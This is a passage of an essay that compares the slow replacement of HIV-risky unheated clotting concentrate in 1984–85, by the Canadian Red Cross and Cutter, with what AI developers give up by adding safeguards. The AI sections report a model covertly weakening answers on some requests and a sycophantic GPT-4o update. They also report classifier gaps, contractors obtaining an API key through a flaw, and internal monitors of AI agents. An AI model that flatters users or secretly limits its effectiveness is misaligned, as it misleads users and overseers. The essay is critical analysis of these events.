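Poyser, the patients' lay representative, said nothing until the end. Frustrated by hours of talk about stock and costs, he then proposed "the immediate and exclusive use" of heated concentrate. The conference reached no clear decision. Two versions of its main recommendation survive. Both call for heated concentrate "as soon as is feasible before May 1985" and allow up to eight weeks in which patients would receive both heated and unheated concentrate. Only one adds the word "thereafter", which moves the end of those eight weeks from 1 May to late June. Krever could not establish which version the conference had approved.

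Perrault and Davey later denied that there had been any plan to use up the old stock. They testified that the Red Cross had separately estimated when the old product would run out and when the new one would arrive, and that the dates happened to coincide. Krever rejected this. A Connaught memo from the time described the aim as introducing heated concentrate by 1 May, "by which time inventories of non-heat-treated product would be depleted". It also recorded an argument over whether the Red Cross should hold back heated concentrate that arrived early or throw the old stock away.

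### Who would pay for the leftovers

The next day Perrault told the executive committee of the Canadian Blood Committee that "the inventory has to be dealt with" unless the committee told him to write it off. The minutes record no answer. Ambrose Hearn, who had chaired the committee, testified in August 1995 that it would have accepted the remark as a statement of what Perrault intended to do. The following morning Hearn said he had been confused and that the conference had already settled the matter, but the minutes fit his first account better.

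The Red Cross could not have lost any money. The provinces paid it more for blood products than it paid the manufacturers, and the surplus went into a trust account from which it recovered all its costs. Its staff evidently did not know this, though Claude Morin, who ran the blood service's finances, testified that his colleagues should have. On 20 June 1985 one of Naylor's assistants estimated that the change would leave 500,000 units of Factor VIII, worth $50,000, and 10,000 vials of Factor IX, worth $200,000, unused. He also worried about returned stock, and wrote that if the Red Cross gave hospitals no credit for it, the provinces could imply that "we had dumped product into the hospitals to cut losses". In November the Red Cross's secretary general was still asking whether the committee would cover the loss. The committee agreed to write off the unused concentrate in December, a year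 after Perrault had raised the issue.

An earlier change would have cost more than the $250,000 estimate, because by the time of that estimate the Red Cross had used nearly all its unheated Factor VIII. At ten cents a unit, destroying the Factor VIII it held in the middle of May would have cost about $294,000, and destroying everything in Naylor's December total would have cost $1.8 million. In January 1985, the Red Cross chose to pay an extra US$370,000, more than it would have lost by destroying the May stock, to split its order for heated concentrate between Cutter and Armour so that it would not depend on one supplier.

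Price also mattered, but mainly in 1984. Davey testified that the Red Cross could not switch without the Canadian Blood Committee's permission, because heated concentrate cost more and the switch would hurt Connaught, which had no heating process. The Red Cross had quarrelled with the committee before over unapproved spending. The dates partly support him, since the Red Cross asked for bids three days after the committee adopted the conference's recommendations. Krever accepted this history but rejected it as an excuse, because the regulator had already told the Red Cross to change. Price also can't explain why the Red Cross was still distributing unheated concentrate in June 1985, when it had a warehouse full of heated product.

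### What the Red Cross told patients and doctors

After the conference, the Red Cross and the Hemophilia Society issued a joint press release. John Furesz, the director of the Bureau of Biologics, proposed an opening that mentioned "some evidence to suggest" that HIV infection "is associated with" clotting products. The Red Cross's lawyers wanted even weaker wording, that "it has been suggested" that infection "may be associated" with them. The text published on 20 December kept Furesz's "some evidence" and the lawyers' "may be". Krever concluded that the lawyers feared admitting the danger of a product that the Red Cross would go on distributing for months.

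Eight days later Derrick and Davey drafted a statement for a federal disease bulletin, in which they wrote that concentrate was "thought to be the primary" cause of AIDS in people with haemophilia. A patient who read only the press release would have had little reason to think the change was urgent. That may help explain why some patients kept using unheated concentrate even after the Red Cross withdrew it in July.

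Naylor sent four memos to the medical directors of the Red Cross's seventeen local blood centres. In March he told them to expect "limited amounts" of heated concentrate in May and June, and said that most long-term users would stay on the unheated product until July. On 30 May he wrote that there was "currently an insufficient supply" for routine requests, when the Red Cross had about nine weeks' supply of heated concentrate. The Hemophilia Society had just called for immediate conversion to heated concentrate, and Perrault answered that the Red Cross would meet its 1 July timetable. Neither the society nor the medical directors knew how much heated concentrate the Red Cross had.

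### Two stocks side by side

Three deliveries of heated Factor VIII reached the Red Cross between 25 April and 1 May 1985. They came to 1,635,860, 2,577,960 and 3,590,380 units, or 7,804,200 in all. Krever converted both stocks into weeks of normal national use:

| Date in 1985 | Heated, weeks of supply | Unheated, weeks of supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| 15 May | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| 1 June | 9.0 | 1.5 |
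| 5 June | 17.5 | 1.0 |
| 13 June | 22.0 | 0.6 |
| 30 June | 21.0 | 0.1 |

The stock of heated concentrate hardly fell in May, because the local centres gave out only about 275,000 units, little more than two days' supply. Over May and June, they distributed less than two weeks' supply of heated concentrate and five weeks' supply of unheated.

The Hemophilia Society's medical committee had drawn up a list of patients who should get heated concentrate first while it was scarce. The list included children, people who had rarely or never needed treatment, and those who had tested negative for HIV. Naylor told the centres to reserve heated concentrate "exclusively" for these patients until July, even though it was by then plentiful.

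Perrault and Davey said that they had promised the priority patients a continuous supply and needed a secure stock to keep that promise. They had some reason to worry, because Cutter had warned in March that its deliveries would be late. In April the Red Cross learned that every batch of heated Factor VIII Cutter was processing apparently contained suspect plasma, and that one contained plasma from a donor who might have had hepatitis B. If the Bureau of Biologics had rejected these batches, only Armour's ten million units would have been left for the year.

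The bureau cleared the batch with the hepatitis risk in mid-May, so Krever chose 15 May as the date on which the Red Cross should have stopped distributing unheated Factor VIII and kept the remainder for emergencies. The Red Cross had often managed with much less than nine weeks' supply in 1983 and 1984. But it kept distributing unheated concentrate for another 47 days, sending out nearly 2.9 million units from the centres.

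Factor IX tests the claim that shortage caused the delay, because Canada had plenty of it. By 4 December 1984 Cutter had heated 10,000 vials made from Canadian plasma, about five months' supply. The Red Cross planned to bring them in at the same time as heated Factor VIII, so patients with haemophilia B had to wait for a product they did not use. A labelling dispute with the FDA then delayed the vials further. The Bureau of Biologics had let heated Factor VIII into Canada with American labels and a sticker, but the Red Cross did not ask it to do the same for Factor IX. Krever estimated that this step alone would have saved about fifty days.

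### The local centres

Patients' treatment in those two months depended partly on who ran the local centre. Charlottetown gave out no heated Factor VIII before July and ended June with eight weeks' supply. Hamilton reissued thirteen vials of unheated concentrate that hospitals had returned, while it had about six weeks' supply of the heated product. Its medical director testified that he had forgotten to tell staff not to reissue returns. Saint John reissued 46 vials in the last five days of June. The centre had held back more than 700 heated vials because, its director said, a badly injured patient might have needed all of them.

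In St John's, Newfoundland, laboratory supervisor Tom Peddle received eighty heated vials on 1 May. He sent 48 to the haemophilia clinic that day and 24 more on 6 May, and kept eight for an emergency. When another 190 arrived on 13 June, he sent them all the same day. Peddle had seen Naylor's memos but decided that choosing the patients was the clinic's job. His medical director, who learned of this only shortly before testifying to Krever's inquiry, said he thanked Peddle for "disobeying a string of instructions". The director admitted that he might have followed the instructions himself until the last minute of 30 June, because he had believed that heated concentrate was desperately short.

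Most of the local directors obeyed the national office in good faith. They had lived with shortages for two years and had no reason to doubt the office when it announced another. Krever found that these directors did not intend to use up the national stock.

### How many people the delay infected

Krever was certain that a faster change would have spared some patients from HIV, but he did not say how many. His most direct evidence came from the five participants in Christos Tsoukas's study who first tested positive after the changeover. Tsoukas thought that all but one of them had caught HIV from unheated concentrate. He accepted that three might have caught it in May or June 1985, while the Red Cross was holding back heated product.

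The study covered about a sixth of such patients, so scaling up its three possible cases gives about eighteen across the country. With so few cases, that figure could easily be several times too high or too low. The estimate also leaves out anyone infected in March or April, when heated concentrate might already have been in use if the Red Cross had ordered it in November.

### Cutter's exports

Cutter, which belonged to the German company Bayer, had profits to protect, unlike the Red Cross or the two French health officials who later went to prison over the use of old stock in 1985. *2 Paths of Bayer Drug in 80's* (Bogdanich and Koli, 2003), a New York Times investigation, used company documents that had come out in lawsuits by American patients. It found that Cutter sold unheated concentrate in Asia and Latin America for more than a year after its heated version got an American licence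 in February 1984. Cutter exported more than 100,000 vials of the unheated product, worth over $4 million.

Cutter also kept making unheated concentrate until August 1984. A telex to a distributor suggests it did so because it had several fixed-price contracts and expected the old product to be cheaper to make. Under a fixed-price contract, the manufacturer can't pass on the cost of yield lost in heating.

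In October 1984 Cutter's president, Ryan (1984), sent haemophilia doctors early results showing that the company's heating process inactivated viruses. Three weeks later, on 15 November, Cutter's Biological Coordinating Committee (1984) noted "excess non-heated inventory" and asked a colleague to look again at foreign markets to "determine if more of this product can be sold". The committee also considered heating some of the stock, but heating would weaken every vial, so only the stronger batches were worth heating. Someone suggested heating two strong batches reserved for Canada and sending Canada weaker ones instead. The Bureau of Biologics issued its directive the following day. In January the Biological Coordinating Committee (1985) was expecting a forecast of when each type of unheated concentrate would run out, similar to the one Naylor had presented in Ottawa.

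Cutter's *1985 Far East Region Preliminary Marketing Plan* explains why the company had "no immediate plans" to sell heated concentrate there. AIDS had not become a major issue in Asia, and hepatitis B was so common that the hepatitis risk of American concentrate caused little concern. In Taiwan, 16 percent of people carried the virus. But the prevalence of hepatitis B did not justify exposing patients to HIV. If a need for heated concentrate appeared, the company would "react to the demand swiftly". Otherwise it would try to keep dominating the market with the cheaper standard product. Demand would arise only if doctors learned of the danger, yet Cutter based its regional budget on the assumptions that AIDS would not become a major issue among Asian haematologists in 1985 and that the company would have too much concentrate that year. It expected to sell only 19,000 vials of Factor VIII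 in the region, for $447,000.

Bogdanich and Koli found that when a Hong Kong distributor asked about heated concentrate in late 1984, Cutter asked the distributor to "use up stocks" of unheated concentrate first. Cutter later assured the distributor that the unheated product posed "no severe hazard". In February 1985 a company task force asked whether Cutter could "in good faith" continue shipping it to Japan, and the shipments continued. Cutter exported more than five million units in the first three months of that year.

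Cutter was more careful where doctors had already turned against the old product. In March 1985 Wood (1985), writing for the company's international division, told a London haematologist that it now seemed "prudent" to stop selling unheated concentrate for use in Britain because attitudes there had changed so much. But three months earlier, Wood (1984) had recorded a plan for unheated stock in Germany, also a rich country, that was at or near its expiry date. Cutter would retest the stock, ask the German authorities to extend the date by at least a year, and sell it for no less than four cents a unit.

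The stock's value depended on customers having no alternative. In June 1985, *Coagulation Update* (Mull, 1985) reported that Cutter was selling 1.5 million units a month in Japan and expected to start selling heated concentrate there in September, after which the unheated product would be "unsaleable". Attempts to reprocess it had left particles in the vials and destroyed much of the clotting factor. Cutter officials discussed trying to delay Japan's approval of their own heated concentrate to clear the old stock first. Bayer said the officials had not acted on the idea.

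### Bayer's reply

Bayer told the New York Times that Cutter had "behaved responsibly, ethically and humanely". It said that some customers had doubted the heated product, that some countries had been slow to approve it, and that a plasma shortage had prevented Cutter from making more. CBS News' *Bayer Sold HIV-Risky Meds* (2003) also quoted Bayer as saying that decisions from that time "cannot be judged on the information available today".

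The point about customers is partly right. A Cutter marketing bulletin from autumn 1984 shows that some American doctors still doubted heated concentrate, and it offered them the unheated kind. But such doubts can't explain the sales to Hong Kong, where the distributor had asked for the new product. Slow approval is a fair explanation for some sales in Japan but a poor one for those in Taiwan, where a health official said that Cutter had not applied until July 1985. Bayer blamed Taiwan's procedures for the late application. The plasma shortage was real, but Cutter had made it worse by using plasma for unheated concentrate until August 1984. The hindsight argument is weak because Cutter's own president had been sending out evidence that heating worked before most of these exports took place.

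*Blood money* (2014), an article in a journal on research ethics, goes further than the newspaper and argues that Cutter realised its concentrate was contaminated with HIV and judged the stock too valuable to destroy. The minutes support only a narrower conclusion, that managers had too much of a product, knew of a safer one and looked for buyers abroad. They contain no comparison of the write-off with the danger to patients. Gary Mull, who had managed Cutter's international sales, told Bogdanich and Koli that nobody had ordered him to sell the stock to avoid a write-off. He said he would not have shipped it if he had had reason to think it was highly infectious. These documents survive because patients sued. Few comparable records are available for the three other American fractionators, which also went on selling unheated concentrate, so Cutter may not have been the worst of the four.

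Nobody knows how many people the exports infected, because many patients' records are gone and there was no HIV test until later. More than 100 people with haemophilia in Hong Kong and Taiwan caught HIV after using Cutter's old concentrate, but some of them must have been infected before February 1984, while Cutter still had nothing safer to sell.

### The FDA's quiet meeting

In May 1985 Harry Meyer, the FDA official in charge of blood products, called the manufacturers to a meeting. Steven Ojala, who represented Cutter, told his colleagues in *Non-Heat Treat License* (1985) that Meyer had pointed out that the companies' licences still allowed them to make unheated concentrate and had asked them all to promise in writing to stop. Meyer could have revoked the licences, but he did not want to draw attention to how long the FDA had let the situation continue. He wanted it "quietly solved without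 alerting the Congress, the medical community and the public".

The companies objected, and Ojala wrote that "everyone had a reason." They cited the value of their stock, and Hyland said it would have to reprocess 18 million units of unheated Factor VIII, about five months' supply for Canada. Some objections were about patients; for instance, heated Factor IX was not yet approved for people with inhibitors. Several companies proposed giving up their licences in stages, beginning with Factor VIII.

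Meyer sympathised but said that none of these reasons justified exposing anyone, anywhere in the world, to HIV. He offered to review pending applications quickly and set another meeting for 17 June. The pressure worked quickly in the United States. Hyland announced its withdrawal, with exceptions, on 11 June, and Cutter stopped American sales on 21 June.

It worked less well abroad, where Cutter did not ask customers to return what they had. Mull put this down to difficulties with customs and licences. In a letter of 26 June, DeHart (1985) encouraged foreign customers to get heated concentrate approved, but accepted that some countries might have to keep using the old kind until then. In a letter of 9 August, Cutter (1985) told the FDA that it had stopped all distribution of unheated concentrate on 21 June. Yet a week after that June date, Mull had described the monthly sales in Japan in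 the present tense. Perhaps that letter covered only shipments from the United States, and the Japanese sales came from stock already in the country. Cutter added that the decision was not "any determination of the safety" of the old product, a disclaimer much like the one the Red Cross's lawyers had sought in Canada.

Meyer later said in legal papers that the exports had been unacceptable and that he could not remember asking for the matter to be settled quietly. According to another company's summary of the meeting, which Bogdanich and Koli also saw, the FDA wanted it settled "quickly and quietly". Meyer pressed the companies harder than the Bureau of Biologics pressed the Red Cross. But a public warning from the FDA in May would probably have made the old concentrate impossible to sell in Hong Kong and Taiwan within days, whatever the companies had agreed to do with their stock.

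## What an AI developer gives up when it adds a safeguard

An AI developer can add a safeguard to every copy of a model that it runs, so it has no old stock to write off. But leftover stock was only one of the costs of heating, and fractionators kept paying for yield loss after the unheated stock was gone. A safeguard still uses computing power on each request, blocks some legitimate requests and may delay a release. If the only adequate remedy is to withdraw a model, the developer loses or angers the customers who rely on it.

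### Computing used on every request

The best-documented example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., January 2025) describes two small AI models that guard a larger one. One classifier reads each request, the other reads the answer as the larger model writes it, and either can stop the exchange. The researchers trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules about what to block. Running the larger model with the classifiers took 23.7 percent more computing than running it alone. The researchers had already limited the extra computing by building the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, instead of the bigger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

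When a developer's computers are fully occupied, a safeguard that adds a share *h* to the computing each request needs cuts the number of requests they can handle to 1/(1 + *h*) of what it was. With *h* at 0.237, the developer must either serve about 19 percent fewer requests or find 23.7 percent more computing. Similarly, a fractionator that lost 19 percent of its Factor VIII to heat would need 23.7 percent more plasma to make the same amount. The first classifiers also raised costs by about the same proportion as heated concentrate did in Canada in 1984, though the comparison is rough because computing is only part of the cost of running an AI service. When computers would otherwise be idle, the safeguard costs little more than the electricity it uses.

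A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, wrote that these drawbacks had "limited the deployment viability" of the first system. They first replaced the original pair of classifiers with a single one that read the request and the answer together. It caught more but needed 50 percent more computing. They then put a less demanding classifier in front of it, so that it read only the 10 percent or so of exchanges flagged as suspicious. Together with more efficient software, this reduced the computing needed to 27.8 percent of what the original system used.

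The last step was to replace the first-stage classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer. The probe needs almost no extra computing, and it sent only about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage. The finished system needed 3.5 percent as much computing as the original pair, a reduction of about 29-fold. The researchers report a fortyfold reduction because they compare it with the intermediate version, which needed more computing than the original pair. If the original pair added 23.7 percent to the computing required, the new system adds about 0.8 percent, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of about 1 percent. Testers who tried to defeat the systems found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in the finished system, so the saving did not come from weaker protection.

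The same two measures, the share of output lost and the extra input needed to make it up, apply to heating and to classifiers:

| Measure | Output lost | Extra input needed |
|---|---|---|
| Behringwerke's heating, by American laboratories' figures | 90 percent or more | At least 900 percent |
| Behringwerke's heating, by its own figure | About 50 percent | About 100 percent |
| Heating with sucrose, 1982 | Under 20 percent | Under 25 percent |
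| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | 19 percent | 23.7 percent |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2026 | About 1 percent | About 1 percent |

The extra computing fell more than twentyfold in a year. The extra plasma fell at least fourfold if Behringwerke's figure and the sucrose result are comparable, which is doubtful because different laboratories were measuring different processes. There is also reason to expect the extra computing to fall further than the extra plasma, because most requests to an AI model are obviously harmless and a developer can run the checks that use the most computing only on the rest. In 1984 a fractionator had no test that could identify the contaminated plasma, so it had to heat all of it.

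Some safeguards still cost more. Anthropic also uses large models to look for misbehaviour by the AI agents that work inside the company. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes the company's August 2026 assessment of catastrophic risks, which describes this monitoring. One monitor, which runs on Claude Opus 4.8, covered a quarter of the exchanges in which an agent using the most common coding tools might do something consequential. The share was 0.2 percent for some other internal traffic. Anthropic probably checks only samples because of cost, though the quoted description does not give a reason.

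A developer also has a reason to wait if it expects a safeguard to need less computing later. If the safeguard would add 24 percent to its computing this year but only 1 percent next year, the developer can save a lot by waiting, but its users go without protection in the meantime. The developer saves computing for as long as it leaves the safeguard off, whereas the saving from using up old concentrate ended when the stock ran out.

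### Legitimate requests refused

Sharma and colleagues tried their classifiers on 5,000 conversations from Claude's public website and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. That is only 19 conversations, so chance could have changed the figure considerably. Cunningham and colleagues had more data. They ran their new system on real traffic for a month starting in December 2025, without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05 percent of requests.

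The two figures come from different measurements, so the apparent fall of almost 90 percent overstates the improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a system of the older design themselves, it refused 0.073 percent of traffic, which makes the like-for-like improvement about a third. Two of their intermediate versions used more compute than the final one and refused less, 0.038 and 0.036 percent. All these figures include some requests that deserved refusal, so the share of legitimate requests blocked is lower.

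An average this small can hide a large loss for a few people. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, and deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology. When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to a less capable model. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that this had frustrated legitimate users. It had retrained the classifier and cut the number of biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85 percent. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results gained most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic accepted that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Drug researchers therefore lost most of the product because of the safeguard. Patients may also lose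 if the research goes more slowly, though nobody can measure that loss.

The safeguard also creates work for programmers who build their own products on Claude. On a support page for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic advises them to write code that detects a blocked request, retries it with the older Sonnet 4 and logs the incident so that they can look for patterns in the mistaken blocks. The work is modest for each customer, but every affected customer has to do it.

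A developer can hide a restriction to avoid complaints, and Anthropic tried this with Fable 5. According to its technical documentation, the model would "limit effectiveness" on requests about developing the most advanced language models, without telling the user. After an outcry, the company agreed to make these interventions visible (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*) and apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison, a programmer and blogger, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Customers who don't know that an answer was weakened can't respond by rephrasing the request or using another product, as they could after a visible refusal, and they may come to distrust good answers too.

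### Delay to a release

Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until it had a more precise classifier. It estimated that waiting would have delayed general access "by weeks or months", and chose to block nearly all biology requests instead. A developer can therefore release a model sooner by accepting more refusals. The estimate was probably fair, because retraining the classifier took several weeks. Staff had to rewrite its rules, consult experts, produce new training examples and check that the retrained classifier still caught dangerous requests.

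Delay is expensive because a model's lead does not last. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had a model more powerful than its best released one and did not intend to release it. Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own capability index. thezvi equates that to about a month of progress but suspects that the index understates the difference. If a month is right, a delay of a few weeks would use up most of such a lead. An unreleased model loses value with time, like concentrate near its expiry date, but its owner can still use it. Anthropic's staff work with Model 2, and the company may have kept it back because it suits internal tasks, so the decision not to release it is weak evidence that a developer will give up revenue for safety.

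Delaying a new AI model has the opposite effect on safety from delay in the blood trade. Patients kept using the more dangerous product while the Red Cross waited, but customers waiting for a new model keep using an older one, which is usually less capable and therefore less useful to someone planning harm. Developers are tempted to release a dangerous model too early because delay is costly, whereas owners of unheated stock were tempted to keep it in use too long because it was valuable.

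### The update that OpenAI took back

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, shows that reversing a small change is very different from withdrawing a whole model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter users and agree with them. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

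Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. But the company's release checks included no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched it, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

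OpenAI chose to launch the update despite a warning, but it did not delay a known fix. The missing test was an oversight, and once staff understood the problem, they removed the update within about two days. The testers' unease was weak evidence of danger, but it should have been enough to delay the launch, because OpenAI already had a working model in service and would have lost little by testing the update for a few more weeks.

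### The model that users wanted back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It reversed the removal within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), people had grown attached to a model known for its people-pleasing style. If so, these customers valued, in part, a milder form of the fault OpenAI had corrected in April.

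OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months and used customers' complaints to improve its replacements. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates how attached users were to GPT-4o. Only paying subscribers could use the restored model, so if OpenAI counted everyone who used ChatGPT, most of them could not have chosen it. Even 0.1 percent is 100,000 people for every hundred million users. Three days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of them had begun building their own versions.

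The withdrawal was also incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that GPT-4o remains available through the API, which lets other companies' programs use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that businesses and universities whose work depends on older models can keep using some of them during a limited transition.

OpenAI deliberately kept GPT-4o, but the record does not show that this delayed a safety fix. When OpenAI announced the model's retirement, it mentioned neither safety nor the lawsuits over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, and it had already removed the worst version in April 2025. The episode does show how much resistance a developer would face if it had to withdraw a popular model because the model was dangerous, since OpenAI gave way within a day when the stated stakes were convenience and taste.

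### Eleven months without a filter

In May 2025, without waiting for its cheaper classifiers, Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers meant to stop them helping anyone build a biological weapon. But in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that these classifiers had not run until April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the report at length.

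The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody was warned about the gap. Leaving the classifiers off saved some computing, but nothing in the published account suggests that anyone wanted the saving or decided that covering this traffic wasn't worthwhile. It was an oversight, more like the forgotten instruction at the Hamilton blood centre than the national plan to use up old stock.

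Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had typed on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the risk to the public.

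The conclusion is plausible, but the check was weakest for red-teaming transcripts, where it mattered most. Anthropic thought an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and a red-teamer would have had an excuse for asking dangerous questions. Staff read only 30 of the roughly 378 that were flagged. If none of those 30 came from an attacker, as many as 34 of the 378 still could have, at 95 percent confidence. An attacker's questions might also look just like an honest red-teamer's, so even reading all 378 might not have ruled out an attacker.

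The gap also affected what Anthropic told the public. It was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report, which did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since changed its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and it thinks the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely. The same August report, quoted by Thezvi, includes evidence for that worry, since filters meant to keep certain harmful transcripts out of training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models "without anyone noticing".

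### Whether software can be changed in hours

One objection to the comparison with blood is that AI developers can respond much faster. A plasma processor needed about six months to produce a new batch, while OpenAI restored an old model in a day. In April 2026, Anthropic received a tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets a program use a model. It contained the problem within 90 minutes.

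The objection is right about distribution. Once a safeguard is ready and the developer has enough computing power to run it, the developer cannot say, as the Red Cross did, that it is waiting for deliveries. It should therefore need a stronger reason than a fractionator did to wait even a few weeks.

But those 90 minutes began when Anthropic learned of the problem, and the ability to repair a fault quickly is of little use until the developer knows about it. The contractors' route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers that block requests. The flag on the feedback platforms went unnoticed for eleven months, longer than the Red Cross took to convert all of Canada after the regulator's directive.

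Software is also as easy to make worse as to make better. Nobody could undo the heat treatment of a vial of concentrate, but one wrong setting removed a working safeguard from 133 million exchanges. A developer therefore has to keep checking that its safeguards are running. If it publishes a model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies and has no more control over them than Cutter had over vials in a foreign hospital's refrigerator.

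### The costs that resemble the blood case

The extra computing a safeguard uses is the closest match to a fractionator's yield loss. Both raise the cost of every unit and, when supplies are short, limit how many people the developer or fractionator can serve. The extra computing for Anthropic's classifiers is 1 percent, which is too little to justify leaving them off a model that needs them. A developer could make a better case for delaying a safeguard that has a large model read everything.

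An AI safeguard can cause a model to refuse legitimate requests, a drawback with no good counterpart in the case of heated concentrate. Heated concentrate treated the same patients as unheated, and the risk that it caused inhibitors was unconfirmed. Developers can measure refusals, and affected users complain about them. That gives a developer a sound reason to make the safeguard more precise. In the meantime, it can send doubtful requests to a weaker model instead of switching the safeguard off.

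Withdrawing a model raises the problem closest to that of unused stock, although the developer has no stock to destroy. The loss would fall on customers who have built working methods around the model or become attached to it. OpenAI waited until nearly everyone had moved to a newer model before it retired GPT-4o, much as the Red Cross waited for its warehouse to empty. But while use depletes stock, it can make customers more dependent on a model, so a developer that leaves a dangerous model on sale to spare them may find it harder to withdraw a year later.

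## Rules that leave the timing open

On 16 November 1984 the Canadian Red Cross's regulator, the Bureau of Biologics, told it to replace unheated concentrate "as soon as possible". The Red Cross finished seven and a half months later, after holding a large stock of heated concentrate for two of those months, and the Bureau never objected. The Bureau had not set a deadline, decided how to verify compliance, or made anyone responsible for checking it.

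### What a rule has to settle

A rule meant to bring a known fix into use has to answer four questions:

1. What must the organisation do?
2. By what date must it do this, or under what condition?
3. What evidence must it produce?
4. Who checks the evidence, and can that person act on it?

Regulatory ambiguity means that a rule leaves one or more of these questions unanswered. It differs from having no rule, when the organisation knows it is free to choose, and from having a clear rule that nobody enforces. An outsider who knew all the facts could tell whether an organisation had broken a clear rule, even an unenforced one, but couldn't tell if the rule was ambiguous.

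Armour's silence about Alfred Prince's experiments may be a case where a clear rule wasn't enforced. If Krever was right that Canadian regulations required the company to report the experiments, Armour broke the rule and the bureau didn't find out. More inspectors might fix that problem, but they can't do much with an ambiguous rule, because it gives them no definite standard to check against.

Many laws demand "reasonable" care and leave a court or an official to decide what that means in each case. Such vague wording works if the person who decides is independent, but in Canada the Red Cross decided for itself what the rule required.

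### The Canadian directive

The bureau sent two letters on 16 November. It told the Red Cross that further reliance on unheated concentrate "cannot be justified" and that it "recommends" replacement as soon as possible. It told the manufacturers that replacement should come "as soon as feasible". Krever found that the officials meant the same thing by both phrases and, despite the word "recommends", intended both letters as orders.

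The directive was also vague about what firms had to do. It called for "heat treated" products but gave no temperature, heating time or required reduction in virus, so Armour's concentrate satisfied it despite being heated for only 30 hours. The bureau had its own standard, a six-log reduction, and in March 1985 Wark Boucher wrote that Armour's process had met it. The federal government later could not find any document to support that statement, and Boucher could not remember what he had relied on.

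The bureau turned down a chance to adopt a deadline. On 26 November Martin Davey of the Red Cross wrote to Connaught, the Canadian fractionator, that the bureau had agreed to let the Red Cross accept unheated concentrate until the end of March 1985. Three days later John Furesz, the bureau's director, telephoned Derek Naylor and objected that the letter made it look as if the bureau had set a timetable. According to Naylor's note of the call, the bureau wanted "the utmost flexibility" over when new requirements took effect, and Furesz's personal opinion was that the Red Cross should decide the timing itself. Furesz told the December conference the same thing.

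The bureau also never asked how much of each product the Red Cross held. It already had a good idea of how much heated concentrate was arriving, because it had to test and release each batch before the Red Cross could distribute it. It could have learned the rest with a telephone call in mid-May.

The timing was left open, and other people interpreted it in different ways. Two of the doctors at the December conference, Peter Koopmann and George Langley, understood that the transition of up to eight weeks would be over by 1 May. Robert Card thought it would begin on 1 May, so he did not ask the Hemophilia Society's medical committee to draw up the list of priority patients until 19 April. Roger Perrault of the Red Cross told the Canadian Blood Committee that the transition could start at any time, and on 1 May at the latest.

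By March, Naylor was giving the local blood centres 1 May and 1 July as fixed dates. In April, Perrault told the Blood Committee's advisers that the conference had decided there would be a two-month transition. An upper limit had become a schedule without anyone deciding that it should. Krever blamed the Red Cross for the delay, but he considered the bureau's failure to monitor the change the most important failure by any outsider who could have stopped it.

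### Whether a deadline would have caused shortages

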